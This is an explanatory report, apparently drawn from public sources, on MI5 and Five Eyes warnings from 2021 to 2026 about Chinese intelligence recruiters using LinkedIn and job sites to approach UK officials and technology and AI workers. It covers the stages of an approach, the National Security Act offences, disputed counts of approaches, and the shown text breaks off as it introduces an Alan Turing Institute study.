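# MI5 warnings about online espionage approaches to UK AI and technology workers

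## Who issues these warnings, and whom have they been aimed at?

Since 2021 MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence agency, has warned that foreign intelligence services use professional networking and job sites to recruit people in the UK who hold useful information. Most of the warnings concern China. Typically, a recruiter or consultant with hidden links to an intelligence service contacts someone on LinkedIn or posts a job advert. The services may want classified information or what MI5 and its partners call "privileged" information, meaning non-public material such as unpublished research or an organisation's internal plans.

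AI and technology companies hold a great deal of such material, and MI5 named AI when it addressed business and universities in 2022. Its later warnings about recruiters, in November 2025 and June 2026, went mainly to people close to government, Parliament and the armed forces.

### The agencies and their kinds of warning

MI5, formally the Security Service, investigates spying, terrorism and covert interference inside the UK. It also has an arm that gives protective advice to organisations and the public. This was called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) until 2023, when it became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA). In a July 2022 speech, MI5's Director General, Ken McCallum, said that critical infrastructure was by then only one part of what needed protecting (MI5, 2022). He added that CPNI wanted to reach ten times more organisations and would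 probably need a new name.

British warnings have blamed two Chinese services, the civilian Ministry of State Security (MSS) and China's military intelligence. MI5 has linked them to somewhat different targets, though news reports often call both "Chinese spies". A third body, the Chinese Communist Party's United Front Work Department, cultivates influence abroad and appears more often in warnings about political interference than in warnings about recruiters.

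One form of MI5 warning, the espionage alert, goes to a particular community and may name the people or organisations that MI5 believes are involved. In the press release *Action to disrupt and deter threats to UK*, the UK government called such alerts one of the main tools for undermining spies' ability to operate. Recruiters are of little further use once their targets know their names. MI5 issues interference alerts in the same way. In January 2022, it used one to tell lawmakers that a London lawyer, Christine Lee, was working with the United Front Work Department to influence British politics.

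Agencies from several countries issue joint bulletins, and the June 2026 bulletin described a method without naming any recruiter. The Director General's speeches reach a wider public and cover many threats. Anyone can consult the NPSA's standing guidance, which includes the Think Before You Link campaign, on malicious profiles, and Applicant Beware, for job seekers.

### From civil servants to technology firms, 2021 to 2023

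CPNI launched Think Before You Link in 2021, mainly for civil servants. MI5 addressed business and academic leaders in July 2022, when McCallum and Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, spoke at Thames House, MI5's London headquarters. It was the first time the heads of the two agencies had shared a public platform. McCallum told the audience that most of what was at risk from China belonged to them, not to MI5. He said that anyone involved in cutting-edge technology, AI, advanced research or product development probably had know-how "of material interest to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

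McCallum was plainly warning people who work in AI, but he covered much more than online approaches. He also discussed covert theft, technology deals that left a British engineering firm in administration, the exploitation of university research, and hacking. His example of the deceptive use of networking sites concerned an expert in military aircraft, and he gave no example of a recruiter pursuing someone in AI.

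The technology industry became the main audience in October 2023. The security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gathered in California for what Edgar's *UK Businesses in Crosshairs of Foreign Espionage, Warns MI5 Director* described as their first joint public appearance. Speaking from Stanford University, McCallum told people at the cutting edge of technology that "geopolitics is interested in you, even if you're not interested in geopolitics". City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* listed AI, life sciences and quantum computing among the fields in which stolen research could cause problems for Western democracies. McCallum also said that suspected Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK. The warning covered investment as well as recruitment, as MI5 had seen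 more than 20 Chinese firms consider or try to gain access to sensitive British technology by investing.

### The alert to Parliament, November 2025

In October 2025 McCallum said that Chinese spies were creating fake job adverts to draw information out of British professionals. The next formal warning had a much narrower audience. On 18 November MI5 sent MPs, members of the House of Lords and parliamentary staff an espionage alert centred on two LinkedIn profiles. *Revealed*, Elliott's report for the broadcaster LBC, identified them as Amanda Qiu of BR-YR Executive Search and Shirly Shen of the firm Internship Union. MI5 said that both were contacting people on behalf of the MSS, and that the alert showed the typical methods of "a specific group of highly active officers".

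The Speaker of the House of Commons, Sir Lindsay Hoyle, circulated the warning with his own letter. Hui (2025), in *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*, quoted Hoyle as writing that Chinese nationals were using LinkedIn "to conduct outreach at scale". Hoyle wrote that they wanted to collect information and lay the groundwork for long-term relationships, and that MI5 had acted because the activity was "targeted and widespread". According to Hui, MI5 also said that other recruiters' profiles like these two were fronts for espionage. Neil O'Brien, a Conservative MP, said that both recruiters had tried to contact his staff.

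O'Brien's remark supports the claim that the approaches took place. The public has to take MI5's word for the link to Chinese intelligence, because neither the government's press release nor the minister's statement gave the evidence behind it.

The government's press release called the two recruiters "legitimate headhunters" working for Chinese intelligence officials. Someone who confirms that a headhunter exists and has a real business may therefore still be dealing indirectly with an intelligence officer. Security minister Dan Jarvis similarly told MPs that the officers often hid behind "cover companies or external headhunters". A cover company is a firm, real or invented, that conceals an intelligence service's part in the approach.

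Jarvis set out the targets in his statement to the Commons the same day. Jarvis (2025), in *China Espionage*, said that China was trying to recruit and cultivate people with access to sensitive information about Parliament and the government. Besides parliamentarians, he listed:

- parliamentary staff
- economists
- think-tank employees
- geopolitical consultants
- government officials

They had their networks and access to politicians in common. He added that China has a low threshold for what it considers valuable and combines small items into a larger picture. This list would include a think-tank researcher who works on AI policy, but not an engineer who trains models, unless they also advised ministers. MI5 did not single out AI workers as a group.

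The measures Jarvis announced also focused mainly on politics. He would coordinate a new counter political interference and espionage action plan, which was to include an elections Bill with tighter rules on donations, new powers against proxy organisations, and longer maximum sentences for election interference. Political parties and the devolved governments would get security briefings by the end of the year, and candidates in the May 2026 elections would get guidance in January. The government would spend £170 million on renewing the encrypted technology officials use. It had also finished clearing its sensitive sites of surveillance equipment made by companies subject to China's national intelligence law.

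Only part of the package concerned the networking sites themselves. The NPSA would work more closely with them to make them "a more hostile operating environment for foreign agents". The package also covered technology businesses through a further £130 million for the following year, some of it to help critical businesses protect their intellectual property. Beyond politics, Jarvis singled out education and advanced manufacturing. Ministers would hold a closed event with university vice-chancellors, and a new advisory service would help manufacturers deal with espionage and intellectual property theft.

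Alicia Kearns, replying for the Conservative opposition, welcomed the proposed power against proxies but thought the overall response too weak to deter anyone. She called the plan for talks with vice-chancellors "quite inadequate", having met "nothing but naivety and intransigence" in her own discussions with them. Her main demand was that the government place China in the enhanced tier of the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, a register of people who act in the UK at the direction of a foreign state. The enhanced tier imposes wider duties for named countries. Kearns also wanted ministers to publish their internal audit of relations with China, and suggested imposing sanctions and cancelling trade talks.

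Jarvis answered that the package was "by any metric, comprehensive" and that the government would go further where necessary. It had not decided whether to place China in the enhanced tier. He defended ministerial visits to Beijing as chances to deliver tough messages, and promised to look at her points about the audit. Lisa Smart, for the Liberal Democrats, called the plan a good first step and pressed him for a date on the register, as did several Conservatives. Almost nobody disputed the warning, but MPs argued over what consequences China should face. The argument was sharper because prosecutors had dropped a case against two men accused of spying for Beijing only two months earlier. A Labour MP, Alex Barros-Curtis, said the news about networking sites was "not new" and asked for a single toolkit to bring together the scattered guidance. Jarvis said he would consider it.

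China denied the accusation. A spokesperson for its London embassy called the claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", accused the UK of a "self-staged charade", and said the embassy had lodged a stern protest. The spokesperson's published remarks did not discuss the two profiles specifically.

### The Five Eyes bulletin, June 2026

Six and a half months later, on 3 June 2026, MI5 and its counterparts, the FBI, Australia's ASIO, Canada's CSIS and New Zealand's NZSIS, jointly released a two-page bulletin, the Five Eyes' *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026) reported that the agencies called the joint notice unprecedented. But NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* noted that New Zealand had publicly raised the same activity in 2024.

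This time the agencies blamed China's military intelligence services, where the November alert had blamed the MSS. The people they were worried about shifted to match. Government and military personnel came first, followed by anyone else with access to classified or privileged information. The agencies then described three groups whom Chinese officers try to cultivate:

- holders of security clearances, especially specialists in defence, foreign affairs, security and intelligence
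- military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific who know about capabilities and activities there
- people who see government information only at second hand or at the margins of their work, including think-tank staff, academics, freelance writers and journalists, as well as others with ties to defence, security, economics or policy

The agencies did not mention AI workers, though an AI researcher could fall within the last group or the general wording about privileged information. The adverts they described were for foreign policy and defence analysts, and applicants wrote trial reports on topics such as the Indo-Pacific and international trade. Engineers could still receive similar approaches, but the bulletin is poor evidence of a campaign directed at them.

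Ministers responded quietly, with a written statement the next day. In it, Jarvis (2026) summarised the bulletin, encouraged everyone to read Applicant Beware, and repeated that the UK would engage with China on areas of mutual benefit while acting against threats. Much of the work he listed was already under way, including the action plan and the £170 million for encrypted technology. He also pointed to £3 million over three years to help universities deal with foreign interference and a £210 million plan for the government's own cyber security. He noted that the first prosecutions under the National Security Act 2023 to involve China had come on 7 May.

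China again rejected the whole accusation, and this time accused the Five Eyes in return. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who called the Five Eyes "the world's largest intelligence network" and the real threat to peace-loving countries, and likened the bulletin to a thief crying "catch thief".

### Warnings since June 2026

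MI5 named AI again on 30 September 2026, in an espionage alert to universities. It said that the China General Technology Research Institute had very strong ties to the MSS and existed mainly to fund academic research that improves the ministry's technical ability to spy. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects the institute funded, on topics including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects). AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reported that this was the first alert MI5 had independently released to the public.

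The institute reached academics by funding research, so no recruiter had to approach them. MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith, and Stan (2026) noted in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* that some may not have known the institute was paying for the project. The alert's publication changes their legal position. Under the National Security Act, it is an offence to help a foreign intelligence service if a person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that their conduct is likely to do so. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) pointed out that anyone taking the institute's money can now be expected to know about the link. It also noted that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and that the ultimate source of an overseas partner's money is hard to trace. Jarvis wrote to vice-chancellors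 asking them to ensure that staff ended any arrangements with the institute. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

McCallum gave his latest annual threat speech two weeks later, on 13 October. The Chinese embassy rejected his remarks on Chinese espionage too, and its spokesperson urged British agencies to stop "misleading the public" (Global Times, *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head‘s claims*, 2026). AI featured heavily in the speech, mostly as a danger in itself or a tool in the wrong hands. According to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), McCallum spoke of AI speeding up the contest between cyber attackers and defenders and producing propaganda tailored to individuals. His greatest worry about its misuse was that terrorists might use it to develop biological weapons.

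## How does an approach lead from a first message to paid disclosure?

An approach usually looks at first like an offer of freelance work. A consultancy pays the target for a short report, then asks for another. The requests then move towards information that the target has no right to share. In their June 2026 bulletin, the Five Eyes agencies divided this process into five stages, from a job advert to payment.

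### Adverts and direct messages

A target can meet the recruiter in two ways. The bulletin describes one, in which the recruiter posts a job on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or the freelance marketplace Upwork, claiming to represent a firm outside China. Applicants send their CVs, and the recruiter ranks the applicants by how likely they are to have access to sensitive information.

Advertising a job saves the recruiter a lot of searching, because applicants willingly send CVs that list their employers, projects and sometimes a security clearance. Applicants also believe they found the job themselves, so they have less reason to wonder why a stranger picked them out.

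The other route starts with the recruiter choosing a target. In the Canadian edition of the Five Eyes bulletin, CSIS describes how proxies identify and research people in sensitive government, business or academic jobs, and sometimes target their friends and family too. The recruiter makes first contact through a recruitment site, then moves the conversation to email or social media as soon as possible. This takes more work per person, but it reaches people who are not looking for a job. The two recruiters whom MI5 named in November 2025 were contacting people directly.

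The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) described two such messages to its reporters in *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. A man calling himself William Harrison wrote on behalf of a Singapore risk consultancy. He offered $300 for analytical articles, plus unlimited bonuses based on quality and client feedback, but named no topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his account showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name.

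The second message came from a "Gregory Thompson", supposedly at a New York firm, who wanted advice about China's repression of the Uyghurs. Thompson later sent a link to a document for comment. The link resembled ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had previously used to steal files, so Thompson may have wanted access to the reporter's accounts more than advice. ICIJ did not establish who ran either firm, but it pointed to a 2025 investigation in which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found dozens of web domains linked to consultancies of the kind described in the bulletin.

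### From interview to payment

Some recruiters skip the interview. Others interview applicants online, conceal their own identity, and may ask about the applicant's contacts in government. They may ask military applicants about their role, unit's activities, and home base or ship. Genuine employers also ask about experience, so the questions need not seem odd. The answers help the recruiter check whether the applicant has the access their CV suggested, and some would be useful intelligence in themselves.

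The recruiter next asks for a trial report that a competent analyst could write from public sources, on a subject such as China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific, or international trade. The recruiter learns how well the candidate writes and how readily they follow instructions, while the candidate gets used to working for an unnamed client. NZSIS described the same pattern in a 2024 case study, in which a harmless request for an article or report slowly gave way to more sensitive questions. Because each request differs only a little from the one before, the candidate may not notice when the job changes.

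The recruiter then says that the client needs more privileged information for any further reports. To a freelancer, this can sound like a routine complaint about quality. By now the writer has put in work and may be relying on the income, which makes it harder to refuse.

The recruiter also moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, describing it as more "secure". A target could easily take this for ordinary commercial confidentiality. The move hides later messages from the networking site, which might otherwise detect the recruiter's account and close it. The timing varies. The bulletin places the move alongside the later requests, but "Harrison" switched to WhatsApp before anyone at ICIJ had written anything for him.

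Recruiters also work quickly. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned in *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* that hiring and payment may take only a few weeks, where a normal employer would need months. Recruiters praise the candidate heavily, answer messages unusually fast and present the work as a limited opportunity. All of this discourages the candidate from checking who the employer is.

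Recruiters pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, and may offer more for more sensitive material. A few hundred dollars is a believable fee for a freelance article. They send the money through services such as PayPal, Wise and Western Union, or in cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the writer has never met. This hides the real payer, but it is also one of the few things that make the arrangement look clearly different from a normal job.

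CSIS described a further step, in which the target meets the "clients" online or in a foreign country. The clients are in fact intelligence officers, and regular payments follow. Even then, recruiters may not reveal that they work for a foreign state, so that the target can plausibly deny knowing it.

### The British aviation expert

The fullest public British example involving technical knowledge comes from McCallum's July 2022 address, which MI5 published. Someone approached a British aviation expert online and put him through an apparent recruitment process, ending in an attractive job offer. He travelled to China twice, where his hosts wined and dined him. They then asked him for detailed technical information on military aircraft and paid him for it. Chinese intelligence officers were running the "company" that had offered him the job. McCallum said MI5 stepped in at this point.

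He did not name the man or the company, date the events, or say how much the expert had disclosed or whether he faced any penalty. Still, the case shows that the method can work on a specialist valued for engineering knowledge rather than political contacts. That makes it a closer parallel for someone who builds AI systems than the foreign policy analysts in the 2026 bulletin.

Aerospace was also a sustained target. In the same speech, McCallum described Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer whom a US court had convicted of economic espionage and stealing aviation trade secrets. Xu belonged to an MSS network that also pursued the aerospace industry in Europe, and MI5 had worked with the network's British targets to limit the damage. McCallum did not connect Xu to the aviation expert.

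McCallum's other examples involved think tanks. An Estonian court convicted a NATO maritime scientist of passing information to Chinese handlers who had claimed to work for one. In Germany, a retired political scientist and his wife, who ran a think tank, passed information to Chinese intelligence for almost ten years. McCallum did not say that either case began online, but the Estonian case shows that handlers can recruit a scientist by claiming to work for a research organisation.

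### Why small pieces of information are worth buying

Most applicants cannot supply secrets, but the recruiters seem willing to pay them anyway. Jarvis's point about combining small items helps to explain why. The Five Eyes agencies said that unclassified material on subjects such as policy, military capabilities and installations becomes useful alongside more sensitive reporting. McCallum said this kind of collection is commonly called the "thousand grains of sand" strategy.

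Each contributor sees only a small part of what is being collected, so someone may honestly believe "I never told them anything important" and still be wrong. Technical information could be pieced together in the same way. In a hypothetical case, one contractor knows which chips an AI company has ordered, and another knows when it plans to start a training run. Neither fact reveals much alone, but together they would help a rival estimate what the company is building. The cases in the bulletin concern defence and policy.

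A modest first disclosure also helps the recruiter get the next one. McCallum read out MI5's 1990 protective advice about Chinese officers who cultivated Westerners as "friends". The officers were patient and aimed to create "a debt of obligation" that would make later favours hard to refuse. He said the internet allowed much greater scale, "but the tactics are identical".

MI5's 1990 advice still mostly fits. The aviation expert's hosts entertained him before they asked for anything sensitive, as the advice would lead one to expect. But MI5 wrote then that cultivation would probably be slow, whereas the NCSC described a cycle of a few weeks for newer approaches. An online recruiter can also rely on fees where an officer once had to build a friendship, and can drop an unpromising candidate and lose almost nothing.

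### AI tools in approaches

In *China's LinkedIn Espionage Is Only Getting More Advanced* (2026), Luke Jacobus of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, saw the joint bulletin as a rare and telling sign of the agencies' shared alarm. The agencies did not mention AI in it, though. The clearest statement that spies already use AI in approaches comes from a 2026 FBI video featuring Roman Rozhavsky, the assistant director in charge of counterintelligence.

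According to the law firm Steptoe's summary of his remarks, Rozhavsky said that foreign spies now use online consultancies and fake people created with AI as cover to offer Americans what looks like ordinary business. They may first ask for research papers or policy analyses, then seek classified data or a company's proprietary information. Steptoe added that AI helps fraudulent firms write credible messages in flawless language.

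Rozhavsky was describing current practice, so his account is better evidence than a forecast. But Steptoe's summary includes no individual cases or estimate of how many approaches involve AI. It also concerns the United States, so it does not show that the recruiters MI5 has named used these tools.

CSIS still lists spelling mistakes as typical of recruiters' profiles and adverts, so better writing would remove a useful clue. CSIS also advises that a reverse image search can often trace a fake profile's photograph, but a newly generated face would have no earlier copies to find. Other weaknesses are harder to fix with AI, such as the phone number and display name that gave "Harrison" away.

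Claims about AI in choosing targets are more speculative. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs argued in *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media* that AI-based tools make it possible to find the "right" users in large datasets and tailor content to them. *Covert Connections*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, similarly suggested that AI makes it easier to analyse personal information. Both claims are about what the technology allows. Ranking thousands of CVs would be an obvious task to automate, but the Five Eyes agencies did not say how recruiters do it.

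Rozhavsky also described a scheme in which the foreign agent applies for the job. Some foreign actors have obtained remote work at US companies, often with stolen identities and help from accomplices who provide computers inside the country. This gives them direct access to data and systems, so they don't need to persuade an employee to disclose anything. Technology companies that train staff to distrust recruiters would still have to check their own applicants.

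### The target's legal position

A target who never learns who the client is may still commit a crime. The four most relevant offences are in the National Security Act 2023, whose espionage provisions came into force in December 2023. These provisions replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911, 1920 and 1939 (Home Office, *National Security Act factsheet*, 2023).

| Offence | Conduct | Required knowledge or intention | Maximum prison sentence |
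|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining or disclosing protected information (section 1) | Obtaining, copying, recording, keeping or disclosing information that is restricted to protect the UK's safety or interests, or that one would reasonably expect to be | The person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the UK's safety or interests | Life |
| Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets (section 2) | Doing any of these things with a trade secret, without authority | The person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that they lack authority | 14 years |
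| Assisting a foreign intelligence service (section 3) | Any conduct meant to give material help to the service's UK-related activities, or likely to do so | The person intends to help, or knows or ought reasonably to know that their conduct is likely to help | 14 years |
| Obtaining a material benefit (section 17) | Obtaining, accepting, keeping or agreeing to accept money or another benefit from a foreign intelligence service | The person knows, or ought reasonably to know, that the benefit comes from such a service or someone acting for it | 14 years, or 10 for agreeing to accept |

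The first two offences also require a link to a foreign state, which the Act calls the "foreign power condition". Broadly, the person must either intend to benefit a foreign power or act on behalf of one when they know, or ought reasonably to know, that they are doing so.

Under the "ought reasonably to know" test, a court asks what someone deceived by a recruiter should have concluded from the facts they actually had. Someone who wrote one report from public sources for a plausible firm had little to go on. A writer who has accepted money from a stranger's account, moved to an encrypted app and agreed to supply non-public information to an unnamed client is in a worse position. Each stage of the approach may add to what prosecutors can say the target should have realised. The recruiter's silence about their employer gives the target little protection, because section 3 of the Act does not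 require prosecutors to identify the particular foreign service.

For people in AI companies, trade secrets are probably the most relevant category. A trade secret is information that specialists in the field do not generally know or have access to, and that would lose commercial value if they did. It must also be the kind of information one would expect a company to protect, even if the company did not. Unreleased model weights or an unpublished training method could well qualify. Prosecutors would not have to show any threat to national security, and most employees know that they may not give away their employer's secrets. The link to a foreign power would often be harder to prove. In 2026, US prosecutors won their first conviction for stealing confidential AI technology for a foreign adversary, according to Steptoe, which did not say whether an online recruiter was involved.

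The rule on material benefits exempts a reasonable fee for goods or services, as long as supplying them is not itself an offence. The exemption does not apply if the report amounts to assisting a foreign intelligence service. Payment through a chain of companies still counts as coming from the service. Someone who learns who the money came from after receiving it can also commit an offence by keeping it, unless they have a reasonable excuse.

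The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, enacted on 8 July, lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in hostile state activity. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that it is now a crime to support or assist a designated body, or to take a material benefit from one. The UK government's *Final stage impact assessment* describes the assistance and benefit offences as building on sections 3 and 17 of the National Security Act 2023. If the Home Secretary designated a company or proxy organisation that spies used as cover, people who worked for it could face these charges too.

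### The UK cases of 2026

In the first half of 2026, police made arrests in one China-related investigation and prosecutors won convictions in another. Neither case is known to have involved online recruitment.

On 4 March, counter-terrorism officers arrested three men on suspicion of assisting a foreign intelligence service. The investigation related to China, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Three people arrested under National Security Act*. Hansard's *China* (2026) records that Jarvis told the Commons the same day that it concerned foreign interference targeting UK democracy, but would not discuss the live investigation further. He cited the November alert as part of a wider pattern of Chinese activity but did not link it to the arrests. In May the police extended the men's bail until August, as Davis reported in *Bail extended for three suspects arrested on suspicion of spying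 for China*.

The other case followed arrests in May 2024. On 7 May 2026 a jury at the Old Bailey found Chung Biu Yuen and Chi Leung Wai guilty of assisting a foreign intelligence service. Yuen, a former Hong Kong police officer, worked at the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office in London, while Wai had been a Border Force officer and a volunteer police constable. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) said they had gathered information and carried out unlawful surveillance to benefit China. Prosecutors described this as "shadow" policing of Hong Kong pro-democracy supporters and other people of interest, according to the Associated Press' *UK border official and former Hong Kong cop convicted* (2026).

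The Standard's *London ETO manager convicted under UK National Security Act* reported that the jury reached its verdict on the assistance charge by a majority of ten to two. Jurors could not agree on a separate charge of foreign interference against both men, but they also convicted Wai of misconduct in public office. Counter Terrorism Policing said he had misused Home Office computer systems while working for Border Force. The Hong Kong government said the allegations had nothing to do with it or its London office.

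Jarvis cited the May case in the written statement that announced the Five Eyes bulletin, although the case did not concern fake job adverts. It showed that prosecutors could secure a section 3 conviction involving China, but it did not test how a jury would treat someone who had believed they were writing for a consultancy. The Five Eyes agencies say that some people who disclosed information through these schemes have faced prosecution, or lost their jobs or security clearances. They do not say how many, or in which countries.

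## How many people have been approached, and how many work in AI?

MI5's most recent public total, from October 2023, is more than 20,000 online approaches. MI5 has said that China wants AI expertise and that spies contact people in technology companies, but it has not said how many of the approaches went to people working in AI.

### What the figure of 20,000 counts

McCallum said at the Five Eyes summit in California that MI5 thought there had been "above 20,000 cases" in which someone had made an initial approach online, up from 10,000 two and a half years earlier. A case is only a first contact, which the target may have ignored. One target can also account for several cases, as could have happened in 2025, when both of the recruiters MI5 named tried to contact the same MP's staff.

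Many reports described the cases as people. The Independent's *MI5 boss says Chinese espionage in UK on ‘epic’ scale* and *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, both gave the figure as over 20,000 people. Mining Technology's *Over 20,000 UK businesses at risk of Chinese espionage, warns MI5 chief* mentioned only businesses in its headline but "people and businesses" in the text. The law firm Lewis Silkin wrote of "some 20,000 instances this year", which still counted separate incidents but attributed a total from several years to a single year.

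If recruiters often contacted the same person more than once, they approached well under 20,000 people. The law firm's version changes the estimate more, because it implies a yearly rate about five times higher than MI5's own figures do.

### The earlier figures

MI5 first gave a total in April 2021, when CPNI launched Think Before You Link. Dunton (2021) reported in *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts* that MI5 knew of more than 10,000 cases over the previous five years in which malicious profiles had approached UK nationals. The targets worked "across virtually all government departments and key industries", and MI5 thought the figure was probably conservative.

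A month later, CPNI's head of personnel security described the figure differently in *Think Before You Link* (2021), a guest post for techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The post said that malicious profiles had approached 10,000 "government officials alone". That wording would exclude people approached at technology companies from the 10,000, whereas MI5's original wording includes them.

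A government press release from May 2022, *New app to counter malicious approaches online*, added to the confusion. It said over 10,000 UK nationals had been targeted "in the last year". But McCallum, quoted in the same release, said MI5 had seen over 10,000 disguised approaches and did not say over what period.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Number | What they counted | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
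| April 2021 | MI5 | More than 10,000 | Approaches to UK nationals in government and key industries | Five years |
| May 2021 | CPNI's head of personnel security | 10,000 | Government officials approached | Five years |
| May 2022 | UK government | Over 10,000 | UK nationals targeted | "In the last year" |
| May 2022 | McCallum | Over 10,000 | Disguised approaches | Not stated |
| October 2023 | McCallum | Above 20,000 | Initial online approaches | Not stated |

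The figures from April 2021 and October 2023 are consistent if both are running totals. The average pace would then have doubled, from 2,000 approaches a year (10,000 in five years) to 4,000 a year (another 10,000 in the next two and a half years).

The government's claim about "the last year" does not fit MI5's running totals. If spies had approached another 10,000 people in the year to May 2022, the total would have reached about 20,000 by then, and approaches would have had to almost stop for the next 17 months. At 4,000 a year, the total in May 2022 would have been a little over 14,000. Whoever wrote the press release probably mistook MI5's running total from 2021 for a single year's figure.

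Even the doubling depends on assumptions. All the totals are rounded minimums, and MI5 might have been counting a moving five-year period rather than adding to the old total. In that case, about 5,000 of the approaches in the 2023 figure would date from before April 2021, and the other 15,000 would have come since then, at a rate of 6,000 a year.

The two totals may also cover different countries. The 2021 figure covered hostile states in general, while press reports tied the 2023 figure to China. If the 2021 figure of 10,000 included Russian or Iranian approaches, Chinese approaches grew faster than the totals did.

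### What MI5 has not published

MI5 has not explained how it decides that a suspicious profile belongs to a spy. This is a serious gap, because most fake profiles have nothing to do with intelligence services. According to the 2022 press release, LinkedIn blocked 11.6 million fake accounts at registration in the first half of 2021. In a University of Portsmouth survey described in the same release, three quarters of 1,000 UK professionals who used LinkedIn or Facebook for networking said they had knowingly received requests from suspicious profiles. Fraudsters presumably sent many of those requests, so MI5 must have some way of separating spies from ordinary criminals.

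MI5 also has not broken the total down by the target's sector or the country behind the approach. Without a breakdown by sector, nobody outside government can work out what share involved AI. The published figures are consistent with a share of 1%, which would mean about 200 approaches to AI workers between 2016 and 2023, or 10%, which would mean about 2,000.

BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* reported in 2021 that a large number of those approached were thought to have engaged at first. MI5 did not give a percentage, or say how many went on to write reports, accept money or disclose anything sensitive, so the total number approached is a poor measure of the damage done.

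Better detection could account for part of the rise, since more investigators and better-informed targets would uncover more cases even if spies sent the same number of messages. CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021) described a campaign that went out across the whole Civil Service in April 2021, just as the period of faster growth began. The campaign's app followed in May 2022, and MI5 said users' reports produced more than 100 new intelligence leads within two months. McCallum said then that MI5 had more than doubled its effort against Chinese activity and was running seven times as many investigations as in 2018.

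There was probably a real increase as well. CPNI's head of personnel security wrote in 2021 that malicious profiles had become much more common as people worked from home during the pandemic. The official also relayed MI5's view that the known cases were the "tip of the iceberg". People who never realise a recruiter was a spy do not report the approach, so the true number could be far higher than any total MI5 has published.

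The 20,000 figure is more than three years old, but there seems to be no later official one. Neither the November 2025 alert nor the June 2026 bulletin appears to have come with a new count.

### What MI5 has said about AI

MI5 has said a lot in public about what China wants, much less about which technology workers China's recruiters contact, and very little about what those recruiters obtain. Evidence that China wants AI technology does not show that its spies contact AI workers online, or that any workers they do contact give secrets away.

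When McCallum named AI in his July 2022 address, he explained the motive by quoting President Xi Jinping. Xi had said that in core technologies where China could not otherwise catch up with the West by 2050, it "must research asymmetrical steps to catch up and overtake". McCallum also said the government was already examining investments in AI, among other areas, under its new powers to block risky deals.

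He went further at the 2023 summit, saying that states which lead in areas like AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology "will have the power to shape all our futures", according to The Independent. He added that authoritarian states were "laser-focused" on these technologies. Earlier that year he had told British researchers that hostile actors were stealing their work with "dispiriting regularity", and listed AI among the fields at risk. In April 2024 MI5 briefed university vice-chancellors on states that steal intellectual property to strengthen their economies and armed forces, according to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*.

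Other security chiefs at the summit agreed with McCallum about the motive. In the transcript published by the host, Stanford's Hoover Institution (2023), Wray put AI first in a list of technologies that adversaries want, and said that China was "keenly interested in stealing our AI", meaning American AI. He described methods including hacking, joint ventures, investments and the recruitment of insiders, so a state has several ways to get AI secrets without contacting anyone on LinkedIn.

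Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's ASIO, said that stolen intellectual property does more harm when the thief also has the expertise that goes with it. Spies might therefore still want to reach people. For example, stolen AI training code would be more useful to a rival who could also ask an engineer why the team had abandoned earlier versions.

There is less public evidence that recruiters target the sector, and it is less specific. When the government launched the app in May 2022, McCallum said that foreign spies were trying to build relationships with people "in government, in high-tech business and in academia". CPNI's post for techUK included digital services and technology among the sectors that malicious profiles targeted. These are the clearest official statements that online approaches reach the technology industry. Neither is specific to AI, though, and a "high-tech business"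 could make satellites, medicines or aircraft engines.

### Why MI5 warned small companies and universities

At the summit, McCallum estimated that 10,000 UK businesses were at risk, but The Independent wrote that MI5 was trying to alert "tens of thousands" of potentially vulnerable companies. Both figures are estimates of how many firms have something worth stealing, not how many firms spies have contacted. They are easy to confuse with the 20,000 approaches.

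Many of these firms were small. McCallum said the work needing protection now included university research, start-ups and the companies that academics spin out of their research. The people involved had often never thought national security concerned them.

Wray said the gap arises as a company grows from "four guys in a garage" into a large business. At some point its technology becomes good enough to interest China, but its security has not caught up. This could easily happen to an AI start-up, which might have a promising model and a dozen staff, none of them responsible for security. Its engineers may also be looking for investors, customers and new colleagues, so a message from an unknown consultancy would not stand out.

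McCallum said it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5, because the openness that exposes such firms also helps them innovate.

### The Alan Turing Institute's study

The most detailed public work on state threats to British AI research is about universities. In April 2025, a security centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published *Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* with academics from Cardiff University. DIGIT's *UK's AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds* described it as the first study of its kind to focus specifically on AI.

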